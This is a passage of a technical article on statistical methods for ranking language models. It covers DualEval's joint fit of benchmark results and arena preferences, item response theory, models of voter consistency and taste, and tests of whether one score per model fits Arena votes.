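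Suppose model A has strength 0.5, model B has strength −0.5, the prompt has sharpness 1, and γ is 4. At difficulty 0, A succeeds 62.2% of the time and B 37.8%, a gap of 0.245, so DualEval predicts a 72.7% preference for A. At difficulty 2, A succeeds 18.2% of the time and B 7.6%. The gap shrinks to 0.107 and the predicted preference to 60.5%, so a close result between two unequal models is evidence about the prompt's difficulty.

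This evidence depends on the choice of curve. If DualEval subtracted the two models' logits of success, the prediction would be σ(a_q(θ_i − θ_j)), and difficulty would cancel as before. An analyst using that formula would conclude from the same close result that the prompt discriminates poorly between models. Li and colleagues compare DualEval with the ordinary Bradley-Terry model but not with this alternative, so their results don't show which interpretation is right.

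Even if the curve is correct, one pair of models can't determine a prompt's difficulty. At difficulty −2, A and B succeed 92.4% and 81.8% of the time, again a gap of 0.107. The same gap could mean that the prompt is too hard for both models, that it is too easy for both, or that it has difficulty 0 and a sharpness of only 0.43. The table shows how a third model, C, with strength 2, would help, and how often A and B would both fail if their answers were independent.

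| Prompt | b_q | a_q | A preferred to B | C preferred to A | A and B both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too easy | −2 | 1 | 60.5% | 55.8% | 1.4% |
| Blunt | 0 | 0.43 | 60.5% | 64.4% | 24.7% |
| Too hard | 2 | 1 | 60.5% | 78.1% | 75.6% |

On the hard prompt, C does much better than A because A usually fails. On the easy prompt, A is already on the flat part of the curve, so C can do only slightly better. But a single vote for C would favor "too hard" over "too easy" by only 1.4 to 1, so an arena would need many votes on the same prompt to tell the two apart. A single both-bad result would favor "too hard" by about 55 to 1.

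With 18 models, each prompt has 153 pairs, enough to trace a curve of how preferences change as strength increases. The estimated difficulty is the strength at which the curve is steepest. For a benchmark question, this is also the strength at which a model succeeds half the time. An analyst can check that against the answer key, but an arena prompt has no record of success to check. For example, if the reward model can't distinguish a good proof from an excellent one, the curve will flatten too early and DualEval will rate the prompt easier than it is.

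### What the experiment found

Li and colleagues tested 18 models from eight companies, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered all 2,100 prompts once:

| Domain | Benchmark questions | Arena prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 300 | 300 |
| Math | 200 | 200 |
| Other expert knowledge | 300 | 300 |
| Everyday requests | 0 | 500 |

Arena's reward model, trained on more than five million human preferences, supplied the main scores. When a person had chosen a winner, the model's choice matched 87.5% of the time in math and between 71.5% and 74.2% of the time in the other domains. Skywork, a public reward model, matched human choices less often in every domain, and its 57.3% agreement in coding was not far above chance.

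DualEval reproduced 88% to 92% of the benchmark results and 68% to 81% of the decisive simulated preferences. The agreement on preferences can't be used to check whether the difficulties are right. Because sharpness is positive, DualEval predicts that the stronger model will win on every prompt, and difficulty changes only the margin.

A better test compares predicted probabilities with outcomes left out of the fit. These predictions were off by an average of 4 to 7 percentage points for benchmark results and 1 to 3 points for preferences. The size of a preference depends on both difficulty and sharpness, so even accurate predictions could come from the wrong mixture of the two.

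The researchers also compared DualEval's ranking with one from benchmarks alone and one from a Bradley-Terry fit to the simulated preferences alone. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Rankings compared | Coding | Math | Other expert knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks alone and preferences alone | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| DualEval and benchmarks alone | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
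| DualEval and preferences alone | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| DualEval and Arena's public ranking | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Preferences alone and Arena's public ranking | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

DualEval is a compromise between votes and benchmark results, and in math the benchmarks dominate. Someone who wants to predict how Arena's voters rank models would do at least as well with the simpler Bradley-Terry fit. The case for DualEval therefore depends on benchmark results capturing something valuable that voters miss.

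Including benchmark results makes the ranking less dependent on the choice of reward model. For everyday requests, which had no benchmarks, DualEval's rankings with the two reward models had a correlation of 0.25. In the domains with benchmarks, the correlations were 0.96 in coding, 0.99 in math and 0.84 in other expert knowledge. The benchmarks explain at least part of the difference, because ranking models in those three domains from preferences alone lowered the correlations to 0.42, 0.62 and 0.35.

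Li and colleagues conclude that benchmarks stabilize the scale when preferences are noisy. That is fair, but some of the stability must come from giving the preferences little influence. With Skywork's poor scores, DualEval's ranking correlated at 0.96 or higher with the benchmark ranking in every domain, and a ranking that mostly follows the benchmarks will change little when the reward model changes.

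The everyday requests also show that a narrow confidence interval can be misleading. Resampling the prompts gave the most precise strength estimates of any domain, with a median standard error of 0.016. This covers the error from having only 500 prompts but not the error from choosing the wrong reward model, which could reorder most of the list.

The best evidence on where the difficulty estimates come from is a comparison of DualEval with and without the both-bad term. In coding, the comparison used AUC, the chance that a random both-bad pair gets a higher failure score than a random other pair. Guessing would give 0.5. The full version scored 0.903, and the version without the term scored 0.622. Removing the term hardly changed preference accuracy, which fell from 0.778 to 0.771.

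So benchmarks, preferences and the assumed curve were together only slightly better than guessing at finding these pairs. The both-bad results supply most of the information about whether an arena prompt defeats the models. (The test's failure score has a quirk, since it uses the weaker model's chance of failing, although a both-bad result requires the stronger model to fail too.)

DualEval can also find the prompts that are most useful for ranking. It scores each one by its Fisher information, which measures how much a result is expected to reveal about strength. For one model on a benchmark question, this is

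a_q² × p_iq × (1 − p_iq)

A question that every model is sure to pass has almost no value for ranking them. In the three domains with benchmarks, the most informative 10% of prompts produced a ranking that had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the ranking from all the prompts. In coding, that 10% was 60 prompts out of 600.

The test was easier than a real application, because it used the same 18 models throughout and kept the difficulties and sharpness values from the full data. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, ran a stricter test on up to 192 models and eight safety benchmarks. They chose questions using three quarters of the models and tested them on the rest. The chosen questions still predicted full benchmark scores better than random sets of the same size, which makes the general idea credible.

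In DualEval, choosing prompts by sharpness alone worked almost as well as using Fisher information, while choosing prompts whose difficulty was closest to the models' typical strength was less reliable. Sharpness may therefore be more useful than difficulty if the only goal is to rank models efficiently.

### Few models, many prompts

Every prompt adds a difficulty and a sharpness to estimate, and only answers from different models can help to estimate them. In simulations, Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, found that the error in model strengths shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, while the error in difficulties and sharpness values shrinks with the square root of the number of models. Asking the same model again can reduce the noise in its answers, but it doesn't add a model. DualEval could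 therefore use ten times as many prompts without estimating the difficulty or sharpness of any one of them more accurately.

Results from 18 models give only a rough estimate of a question's difficulty. Suppose an analyst already knows every model's strength, the question has sharpness 1, and every model has a 50% chance of passing, which is the best case for right-or-wrong results. The standard error of the difficulty is then 1/√(18 × 0.25), or 0.47 logits, so the 95% interval extends 0.92 logits in each direction. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 logits would take 400 models.

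The 18 models aren't fully independent either. Six are from OpenAI and four from Anthropic, and related models may fail on the same prompts. But reward scores are graded, and a graded result can contain more information than a pass or a fail. Takayama and Shimizu show this with the probabilities that some models assign to the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Their simulations started with 100 models whose answers were scored right or wrong. Adding 50 models with probabilities improved the question estimates slightly more than adding another 100 scored right or wrong. But they assumed that both kinds of result have the same expected value, and nobody has shown that this holds for a reward score and a success on the same prompt.

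A study of about the same size gives a realistic idea of the precision. In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 models grade pupils' answers to science questions. Each answer was an item, and a model succeeded if it chose the right grade. Model abilities estimated from two halves of the answers correlated above 0.99, while difficulties estimated from two halves of the models correlated at 0.79. The researchers left out sharpness because it would have added another parameter for every answer.

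Sharpness is harder to estimate, even with far more models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and picked the 25 questions that were sharpest in one half. On two benchmarks, those questions kept only 28% and 38% of their sharpness in the other half, so much of the apparent sharpness was luck. Adding prior assumptions that discouraged extreme values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. DualEval's penalty has a similar purpose, but DualEval has only about a tenth as many models.

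Leaving sharpness out isn't safe, because statistical tests rejected equal sharpness on all eight safety benchmarks. The choice of software also matters. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran 18,000 simulated conditions in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* They found that classical methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks, while faster ones could give unreliable rankings and question estimates when there were few models or their strengths weren't normally distributed.

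Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) address the computing problem in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*. Their algorithm fitted 2,211 models and 12,032 questions, a case on which a standard package failed. Precise prompt difficulties for today's best models would still be hard for an arena to estimate, because only a few dozen such models exist.

### Which difficulties the data determine

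Some of the difficulties that DualEval reports depend on its penalty as well as the data. Li and colleagues report a difficulty of 1.57 for a coding question that none of the 18 models solved, and −1.44 for one that all of them solved. Without a penalty, maximum likelihood would raise the difficulty of the unsolved question without limit, as it would the strength of a model that has won every battle. DualEval's penalty stops the increase at 1.57, and a weaker penalty would have given a larger number. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed such questions before fitting.

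The same thing can happen with sharpness. When a question perfectly divides strong models from weak ones, more sharpness always improves the fit, so the penalty again has to limit it. The five models that solved a programming problem called Stone XOR were also the five that DualEval rated strongest. DualEval gave the problem a sharpness of 72.7, which means the chance of success rises from 10% to 90% over 0.06 units of strength.

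The difficulties are also not distances on a fixed scale. DualEval sets the average strength to zero, which fixes the origin, but only the penalty determines the unit. Changing the unit would not change the order of the difficulties.

Subject to those limits, the difficulties of benchmark questions are real measurements. Models either passed or failed, so questions that some models pass and others fail can be ranked by difficulty, with an uncertainty that depends mainly on the number of models. Arena prompts differ because the researchers had to infer failure from low reward scores.

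Reward models are usually trained using only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, as *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) explains. Human preferences therefore can't fix the level of scores on a prompt, as in the basic version of Prompt-to-Leaderboard. DualEval's reward model was trained this way, yet DualEval compares score levels between prompts when it decides which pairs are both-bad.

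The levels may still be informative. A network that has learned to score refusals and broken code low will probably do so on any prompt. But it might also give low scores to all answers on an unfamiliar topic, including good ones. The researchers checked their reward model only on votes with a clear winner, which can't show whether two low scores mean two bad answers. They could compare the pairs it rates as both bad with votes in which people rejected both answers, which Arena's public data records.

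A separate problem is that the 15% cutoff applies within each domain, so DualEval flags about the same share of pairs whether the answers are mostly excellent or mostly terrible. If every model improved equally on every arena prompt, the rescaled scores and the flags would stay the same. DualEval's both-bad results can at best show which prompts in a domain are harder than others, not how often the models fail.

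The evidence is also unbalanced, because both-bad pairs push the chances of success down but no result on an arena prompt counts directly as a success. Only the preferences, the benchmarks and the penalty hold the chances up. Everyday requests have no benchmarks, so for them the data don't record any answer as good.

Anchoring also assumes that a single strength determines both benchmark success and preference. That is doubtful in math, where the two rankings have a correlation of 0.57. Even two ways of scoring the same benchmark can disagree. Takayama and Shimizu compared 22 models that appear on two public leaderboards for MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Scoring answers as right or wrong tended to give higher ability estimates than using the probabilities that models assigned to the correct options. The difference is likely to be larger between checking code and judging which of two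 explanations reads better.

A model's ability score depends on the formula used to estimate it. *Position* (2025), which argues that evaluators should state what they mean by capability, notes that two models with equal accuracy can receive different ability scores if the questions they miss differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. Anchoring to a benchmark therefore means relying on assumptions about how to measure ability as well as on the benchmark's answer key.

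Another result suggests that the method affects the estimates for arena prompts. Difficulty and sharpness rose together on arena prompts in all four domains, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.73, while on benchmark questions the correlations were between −0.36 and 0.13. Li and colleagues attribute the arena pattern to the way continuous reward scores feed into both parameters, so it may not support the common belief that hard prompts separate models better. Arena prompts may still differ from benchmark questions in this respect, but testing this would require human judgments on a crossed design.

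### AutoEvals as a source of crossed data

Arena already has much of the machinery for collecting crossed data. In July 2026 it launched AutoEvals, which use a reward model to rank new models before people have voted on them. Arena describes the process as follows:

1. Sample real prompts and answers from past battles.
2. Have the new model answer each prompt, replacing one of the original answers.
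3. Let the reward model score both answers and turn the difference into a vote with a probability for each side.
4. Combine these votes with human votes between other models and compute the usual Arena scores.

To test this, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rank models released later. The resulting ranking correlated at more than 0.98 with the one from human votes. AutoEvals identified the better of two models more than 90% of the time when the true gap between them exceeded 10 points, and every time when it exceeded 15.

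This is much better than the agreement of about 74% on single votes in the DualEval study. The figures are compatible because mistakes on individual prompts can average out over thousands of prompts. They average out less well in an estimate of one prompt's difficulty from a few dozen answers. Some errors favor particular models and don't average out at all. Zhu and colleagues found that popular reward models scored Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model already tuned on preferences, above some models that were much stronger according to Arena's votes.

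AutoEvals don't yet produce a crossed design, since the published procedure adds only one new answer to each sampled prompt. Arena could create one by giving every model the same sample of prompts. Fifty models and 1,000 prompts would require 50,000 answers and no new voters. The data would be good for estimating sharpness and for finding prompts that reverse the usual order of models. It would have the same weakness as DualEval for estimating difficulty, because AutoEvals also use only differences in scores, which leave the level of each prompt unknown.

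People would have to supply that level, but they wouldn't need to judge every answer. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) estimates human preferences, using an automated judge's predictions as extra information. Its framework can also estimate average ratings where people have rated answers. An arena could have all its models answer the same 300 prompts, ask several people whether each answer is acceptable, and use a reward model to extend the results to more prompts. With 18 models and three people per answer, that would take 16,200 judgments, far fewer than the votes Arena has already collected.

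## Whether voters are consistent enough for the estimators

Extra human judgments improve a ranking only if people vote roughly as the model assumes. Arena's Bradley-Terry fit has no term for a voter's habits or tastes, so a careful programmer and a bored visitor count as equally good sources of evidence. The plain fit makes four assumptions about voters:

| Assumption | Effect on the scores if it is false | What would reveal the problem |
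|---|---|---|
| Votes are independent | Confidence intervals are too narrow | Voter numbers that link one person's votes |
| All voters see the same gaps in strength | Scores blend different tastes | Several votes per voter |
| All voters are equally consistent | Gaps are distorted, and sometimes the order | Many votes per voter |
| Voters favor neither side of the screen | Gaps shrink, or shift if sides aren't random | A record of which answer was on the left |

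Even a slight correlation between votes by the same person makes scores less certain. If each person cast ten votes, and any two of them had a correlation of 0.05 after accounting for the models' strengths, the variance of a score would rise by a factor of roughly 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45. Correct confidence intervals would then be about 20% wider than ones that treat the votes as independent. An analyst can correct for this by resampling whole voters instead of single votes, but that requires voter IDs, which LMArena's 2025 release doesn't include.

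A preference for one side of the screen does little harm if the site assigns sides at random. Suppose voters give the left answer a bonus of 0.5 logits. A model with a lead of one logit then wins 82% of votes on the left and 62% on the right. Its average win rate is 72%, which implies a lead of 0.94 logits, close to the true lead. But a model that always appeared on the left would gain 87 Arena points. As long as models swap sides, the bias can be estimated and corrected with one extra term in the regression, like the home advantage in sports that Fang and colleagues mention. Arena added such a term in May 2026 for a newer kind of battle. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends one for automated judges too, along with a term for each judge's affinity for each model.

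### Severity cancels, but consistency does not

Voters also differ in how strict they are and how reliably they notice which answer is better. A stricter voter marks both answers down equally, so strictness, like prompt difficulty, doesn't affect which answer wins. However, strictness and prompt difficulty can't be told apart in both-bad votes.

Voter consistency, k_v, multiplies the gap instead:

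ln [ P(voter v prefers i) / P(voter v prefers j) ] = k_v (θ_i − θ_j)

A voter with a consistency of 0 chooses between the two models at random. Suppose model i leads by one logit, half the voters have a consistency of 2, and the other half have a consistency of 0. Their average consistency is 1, but model i wins only 69% of their votes, so its lead appears to be 139 Arena points instead of 174.

Differences in consistency can also change the order of the models if careful and careless voters judge different pairs. Suppose models A, B and C have strengths of 1.2, 1 and 0. Careless voters (k_v = 0.5) comparing A with C would give A a lead of 0.6 logits, while careful voters (k_v = 2) comparing B with C would give B a lead of 2 logits. With no direct votes between A and B, the leaderboard would put B 1.4 logits ahead of A, even though A is stronger. Arena mostly avoids this by assigning models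 to voters roughly at random.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, simulated judges who differed in consistency. As the number of votes grew, the 95% intervals from the ordinary Bradley-Terry model contained the true scores less and less often, because they narrowed around the wrong values. Every simulated judge saw the same mix of pairs, so with unlimited votes the model would still have put the scores in the right order, with errors only in the gaps between them.

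Their method estimates each judge's consistency along with the models' strengths. They prove that votes identify both, up to a shift and a change of scale, if at least two models differ in strength and every judge can receive every pair. The models must differ because, if all were equally strong, a careful judge's votes would look like a careless one's.

In the proof, the number of votes per judge grows without limit, but most visitors to an arena cast only a few. Even if a voter with a true consistency of 1 cast 100 decisive votes, each between models half a logit apart, the 95% interval for that consistency would run from about 0.2 to 1.8. More voters don't help, because each adds another consistency, k_v, to estimate. With one vote per voter and no limits on k_v, an analyst could make any ranking fit perfectly by giving a huge positive k_v to everyone who agreed with it and a huge negative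 one to everyone who disagreed.

A prompt's sharpness multiplies the gap between models, just as a voter's consistency does, so a vote depends on the product of the two. Someone who asks only for limericks, on which the models hardly differ, therefore looks like a careless voter. Separating consistency from sharpness would require several people to judge the same prompts, which almost never happens on an arena.

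### From Crowd-BT to am-ELO

Researchers began modeling unreliable voters well before chatbot arenas existed. *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) introduced Crowd-BT for paid online workers who compare documents or images. It gives each worker a number η between 0 and 1, the probability that the worker reports the preference generated by the Bradley-Terry model rather than its opposite. A worker with η = 0.5 is guessing. According to *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019), the method keeps the estimates finite when data are sparse by adding an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item.

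Crowd-BT and k_v describe different kinds of voter error. A Crowd-BT worker with η = 0.8 and a voter with k_v = 0.57 both pick the stronger model 64% of the time when it leads by one logit. When it leads by four logits, the Crowd-BT worker picks it 79% of the time and the other voter 91%. Crowd-BT suits people who sometimes click the wrong button, however obvious the choice, while a low k_v suits people who miss small differences but notice large ones. Xu and colleagues prefer k_v for language models acting as judges, which seldom give deliberately wrong answers. Anonymous visitors to a website may well click the wrong button at times and also miss small differences.

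Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, brought a consistency parameter to arena votes. For each vote, let W be 1 if model i won, 0 if it lost and ½ for a tie, and let P be the probability of a win for i under the formula with k_v. The method chooses the strengths and consistencies that maximize

Σ [ W ln P + (1 − W) ln(1 − P) ]

The fitted k_v is higher for voters whose choices more closely follow the gaps in the overall ranking. It measures agreement with the crowd's ranking, which is not necessarily good judgment.

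As with prompt sharpness, the formula does not fix the scale. It also does not fix the direction, because reversing the sign of every strength and every consistency k_v leaves the predicted votes unchanged but reverses the leaderboard. Liu and colleagues therefore require the consistencies to sum to 1, assuming that most people vote responsibly. When they dropped this constraint and ran the fit from five random starting points, two runs produced one ranking and three produced its reverse.

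A negative k_v means a voter tends to prefer the model the ranking puts lower. A clearly negative value suggests that the voter is voting backwards on purpose or wants something different from a chatbot than most voters do. Liu and colleagues say a voter with a negative k_v might be voting inconsistently or arbitrarily. But arbitrary votes should give a value near zero, and with few votes chance alone would make it negative about half the time.

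The data were 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from April to June 2023, which came from 13,000 internet addresses, or about 2.5 per address. Liu and colleagues kept only people with at least 50 votes, which left 20 models and 42 voters who had cast 4,321 votes, or about 103 each. The method covered about 13% of the votes and a tiny fraction of the voters.

On held-out votes, am-ELO had an AUC of 0.758 (guessing gives 0.5), compared with 0.750 for the same fit without the voter consistency parameter. The gain is about as large as the spread of 0.007 reported for each figure, so the evidence that the parameter improves predictions is weak.

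The method did better at finding voters whose records the researchers had corrupted. Accuracy was about 90% when they flagged every voter with a negative consistency value, and 95% when they raised the cutoff to 0.005, about a fifth of the average value. In most of these tests, the corrupted records also disturbed am-ELO's ranking about 30% as much as they disturbed the other methods' rankings.

These tests were easier than catching a real careless voter. Even the "random" corruption changed every decisive vote into a tie or a win for the other model. A person clicking at random would agree with the original result much more often, and so would be harder to distinguish from an ordinary voter with a run of close battles.

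### Inconsistent voters or different tastes

The main objection to such methods is that a person with unusual but steady tastes looks like a bad voter. Suppose two groups vote on three models. Everyone has a consistency of 1, but the groups see different strengths:

| Model | Strength for group 1 (60% of voters) | Strength for group 2 (40% of voters) | Pooled score, with C at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
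| A | 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.56 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The ordinary Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first, 41 Arena points ahead of A and 98 ahead of C. B wins because both groups like it fairly well, although it is nobody's favorite. C comes last even though 40% of voters like it best. A pooled score thus describes how a model does on average among the people who happen to vote. If group 1 grew to 80% of voters, A would overtake B even if the models and people's tastes stayed the same.

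More votes make these scores more precise without revealing the disagreement between voters. The pooled votes deviate so little from a single Bradley-Terry model that it would take about 14,000 votes on each pair for the mismatch to reach twice its standard error. The disagreement would be much easier to see if the data showed which votes came from the same person. Someone who had picked A over C once would do so again 82% of the time, compared with 58% for voters in general. But that consistency might arise because the person keeps sending the same kind of prompt.

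If each voter cast enough votes, am-ELO would give everyone in group 2 a negative consistency and rank the models A, B, C. Group 2's votes for C would then count as evidence against C. Liu and colleagues propose that platforms warn or exclude people with low consistency and reward people with high consistency, which in this example would mean rewarding voters for agreeing with the majority. They acknowledge that one number captures little more than a voter's discernment and agreement with others.

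One way to test voters' consistency is to check whether they contradict themselves, which doesn't depend on whether they agree with anyone else. *Who can we trust?* (2026) did this for language models acting as judges, by counting cycles in which a judge preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Its learned consistency parameter agreed with this measure and had a correlation of 0.72 with how well each judge's rankings matched human ones. This is good evidence that the parameter can detect noise. But arena visitors rarely compare three models on the same prompt, so cycles in their votes could just as well come from differences between prompts.

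A fuller reply is to model taste separately. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, add a second term:

logit of P(judge v prefers i to j) = k_v (μ_i − μ_j) + (d_vi − d_vj)

Here μ is the average ranking across judges, and d_v contains the judge's departures from it. In the example, a coding expert prefers a terse, correct program to a polished one with a fatal bug, while two general judges prefer the polished one. The correct program wins 31% of the pooled votes. The fit with the extra term gives all three judges the same k_v and treats the expert's preference as a disagreement.

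The disagreement term also improved predictions more than consistency did on real data. On a set of Chatbot Arena comparisons where some judges were language models, the full model predicted 65% of held-out votes correctly. A model with consistency alone predicted 58%, the same as plain Bradley-Terry. On three other datasets, consistency alone added at most one percentage point, and the disagreement term added between one and eight more. This suggests that judges differed more in what they preferred than in how reliably they chose.

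Separating taste from consistency only partly answers the objection. In the two-group example, the model of Yu and colleagues would keep B first, an improvement on am-ELO. But it would still give group 1 a k_v of 2.3 and group 2 about −0.9, because k_v measures alignment with the average ranking. A platform that used k_v to exclude voters would therefore exclude the minority. The main version of the method also needs every judge's own comparisons to connect all the models, which is realistic for a fixed panel but not for passing visitors.

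### A ranking that represents minorities

In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) accept that voters disagree, and they propose a different goal for the leaderboard. They start with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users rank them from a to f and 40% rank them in reverse. A second population has ten smaller groups with mixed rankings. For every pair of models, the share of users who prefer one to the other is the same in both populations, so Bradley-Terry ranks the models from a to f in both.

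If users try only the top three models, 40% of those in the first population will find only the three they like least, while everyone in the second will find a favorite.

Their remedy is a property called local stability. A set of k models is locally stable if, for each model outside the set, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to every model in the set. A ranking is locally stable if its top one, its top two and so on are all locally stable sets. In the six-model example, 40% of users prefer f to all of the top three, which exceeds the limit of one third, so that ranking is not locally stable. The property is fairly lenient, though. In the earlier three-model example, 40% of users prefer C to both of the top two, B and A, but the limit for two models is one half, so the ranking is locally stable.

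The algorithm builds a set of k models in rounds:

1. Choose a group of models that represents many users well.
2. Use pairwise votes to find the users whom it represents poorly.
3. Choose a smaller group of models for those users, and repeat until the set is full.

It turns sets into a ranking by building sets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more models, then listing the models that are new in each set, in that order.

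Haghtalab and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the share of users who prefer any one omitted model to the whole set of k models is at most about 16/k. The number of votes needed from each user grows roughly in proportion to k. For a top ten, the bound is 160%, so it guarantees nothing. For rankings built by doubling, the bound is about 64/k, which is still above 100% for a leaderboard with 53 models. The proof shows that the approach works in principle for long lists, but the evidence for using it on an arena comes from simulations.

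For the most realistic one, they took the top 20 models in LMArena's 2025 release and ranked them with Bradley-Terry in each of the 20 largest prompt categories. They then simulated users whose rankings clustered around these category rankings. When users stayed close to their category's ranking, the top four and the top five of the overall Bradley-Terry ranking both violated stability. For the top five, this means over 20% of users preferred one omitted model to all five. With more variety within categories, only the top five violated stability, and with the most variety, neither set did. Both new ranking methods, the one above and a variant that adds one model at a time, were stable throughout.

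This shows that ordinary scores can leave out a sizable group of users under plausible conditions. But the simulated groups were defined by type of prompt, and a real person may send both code and poetry. The method also assumes that each user has a fixed ranking and always votes by it. It only works if it can choose which pairs each user sees, so it can't run on votes an arena has already collected.

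### How a few votes can change the leader

Even if all voters share the same tastes, a close ranking can depend on a few votes. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, searched for the votes with the most influence on a ranking. Reversing three votes in a sample of 57,477 from Arena changed the top model. Changing randomly chosen votes barely affected the order. Swapping two models so that their confidence intervals didn't overlap in the new order took about 13 times as many changes on average, but still well under 1% of the Arena sample.

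The most influential votes are usually upsets. In a Bradley-Terry fit, a vote's pull on a model's score equals the difference between the result and the predicted probability. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a win pulls its score up with a weight of 0.05, and a loss pulls it down with a weight of 0.95. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that removing two votes from the same sample changed the leader. In both votes, a version of GPT-4 had lost to a model ranked 43rd or lower. A single careless vote on a mismatched pair can therefore affect the scores more than many sensible votes.

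Close races are fragile with any judge, so this fragility doesn't prove that arena voters are careless. In the same study, removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team. Huang and colleagues also cite a test by Zhao and colleagues in which random votes replaced 10% of the real ones, and two models moved by up to five places. Random votes spread evenly over all pairs shrink the gaps between models without favoring any model. With 10% random votes, a model that had won 60% of its battles would win 59%, but models separated by only a few points can easily swap places.

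### Filters and experts

On September 17, 2025, Arena began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns because it considered their votes arbitrary. In January 2026 it began applying its filters more consistently and made other repairs to its data, and the rankings changed little. Arena's announcement doesn't describe its test for anomalous voting, and a filter based on disagreement with the leaderboard could remove people with unusual tastes.

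Some tests avoid this danger. If the site assigns sides at random, a voter who judges only the answers will pick the left one half the time, whatever their taste. The chance that such a voter picks the same side in all of 20 decisive votes is about 1 in 520,000, so a filter can safely remove anyone who does. It would miss people who click at random, because their clicks also split evenly between the sides.

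Comparing visitors with experts is another way to check vote quality. Huang and colleagues found that rankings from MT-bench, which uses 80 designed questions and expert judges, were much steadier than those from crowd arenas. Changing the MT-bench leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. They suggest that the expert judges and careful questions explain this steadiness. But when language models judged the same benchmark, changing the leader still required removing 1.7% of the votes, so the questions and the small field of six models probably account for much of the difference.

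The 2024 paper that introduced Chatbot Arena compared crowd votes with those of experts who fact-checked a sample of battles between GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker models. Crowd voters and experts agreed 72% to 83% of the time, while pairs of experts agreed 79% to 90% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If a voter and an expert each independently preferred the stronger model 75% of the time, they would still agree on 62.5% of battles. Even so, the crowd noticed much of what experts did in early 2024, when weaker models' mistakes may have been easier to spot than they are now.

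## Whether one score per model fits the votes

Even perfectly consistent voters could cast votes that one score per model can't describe. Arena's leaderboard and the argument that difficulty cancels both assume that gaps in logits add up, so A's lead over B plus B's lead over C must equal A's lead over C. Users also compare A with C directly, so their votes can test this assumption.

In an earlier example, A beat B in 60% of votes, B beat C in 60% and A beat C in 80%, and no set of scores could reproduce all three results. In general, according to *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026), one score per model can exactly reproduce a set of win rates if and only if their logits add up to zero around every loop of comparisons. In the example, the logits around the loop from A to B to C and back to A add up to 0.405 + 0.405 − 1.386 = −0.576.

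This can happen even when the order of the models is clear. Here A beats both B and C, and B beats C. A's win rate against C is also at least as high as A's against B and B's against C, a condition that *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) calls strong stochastic transitivity. Additive logits further require the logit for A against C to equal the sum of the logits for A against B and B against C.

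Testing whether one score per model fits the votes requires closed loops of comparisons, such as A with B, B with C, and C with A. If users had compared only A with B and B with C, one score per model would fit any votes perfectly. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, prove this for any network without loops. They also note that researchers nearly always assume additivity, meaning that one score per item is enough, and rarely test it. With 53 models, there are 1,378 pairs and 52 free scores, which leaves up to 1,326 independent checks.

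### Testing all the loops together

Chance also produces loops that don't add up, because each win rate comes from a limited number of votes. Xing allowed for this in a test on 57,477 Arena battles:

1. Drop the ties and keep only pairs with at least 100 decisive votes. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes, which allow 43 independent checks.
2. Split the observed logits into a part that one score per model can reproduce and a remainder that runs around the loops.
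3. Simulate the votes 2,000 times from the fitted Bradley-Terry model and measure the remainder each time.

The remainder made up 4.2% of the squared logits. In the simulations it averaged 2.5%, and it reached 4.2% in fewer than one in a hundred of them. One score per model therefore doesn't fit these votes exactly.

But the misfit is small. After a rough correction for chance, the best possible scores lose about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, where a fair coin toss carries one bit. No single loop stood out. When Xing counted ties as half-wins, as Arena does, chance alone would have produced a remainder this large 6% of the time. Xing also warns that pooling votes from different prompts and voters could cause the misfit, as it did in the earlier example with blunt and sharp prompts.

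### Votes between related models

Testing all the loops together shows little about where the scores fail. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* starts from a more specific prediction in choice theory, that the better of two nearly identical options should win more often than its overall score implies, because people compare the two on the few details in which they differ.

The main data are 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before using any votes, the researchers labeled each pair of models as two versions of one model, two sizes from one generation, two other models from the same lab, or unrelated. They then compared direct and indirect evidence for each pair with at least three opponents in common:

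1. Calculate i's lead over j from their own decisive votes.
2. For each shared opponent, subtract j's lead over that opponent from i's lead over it.
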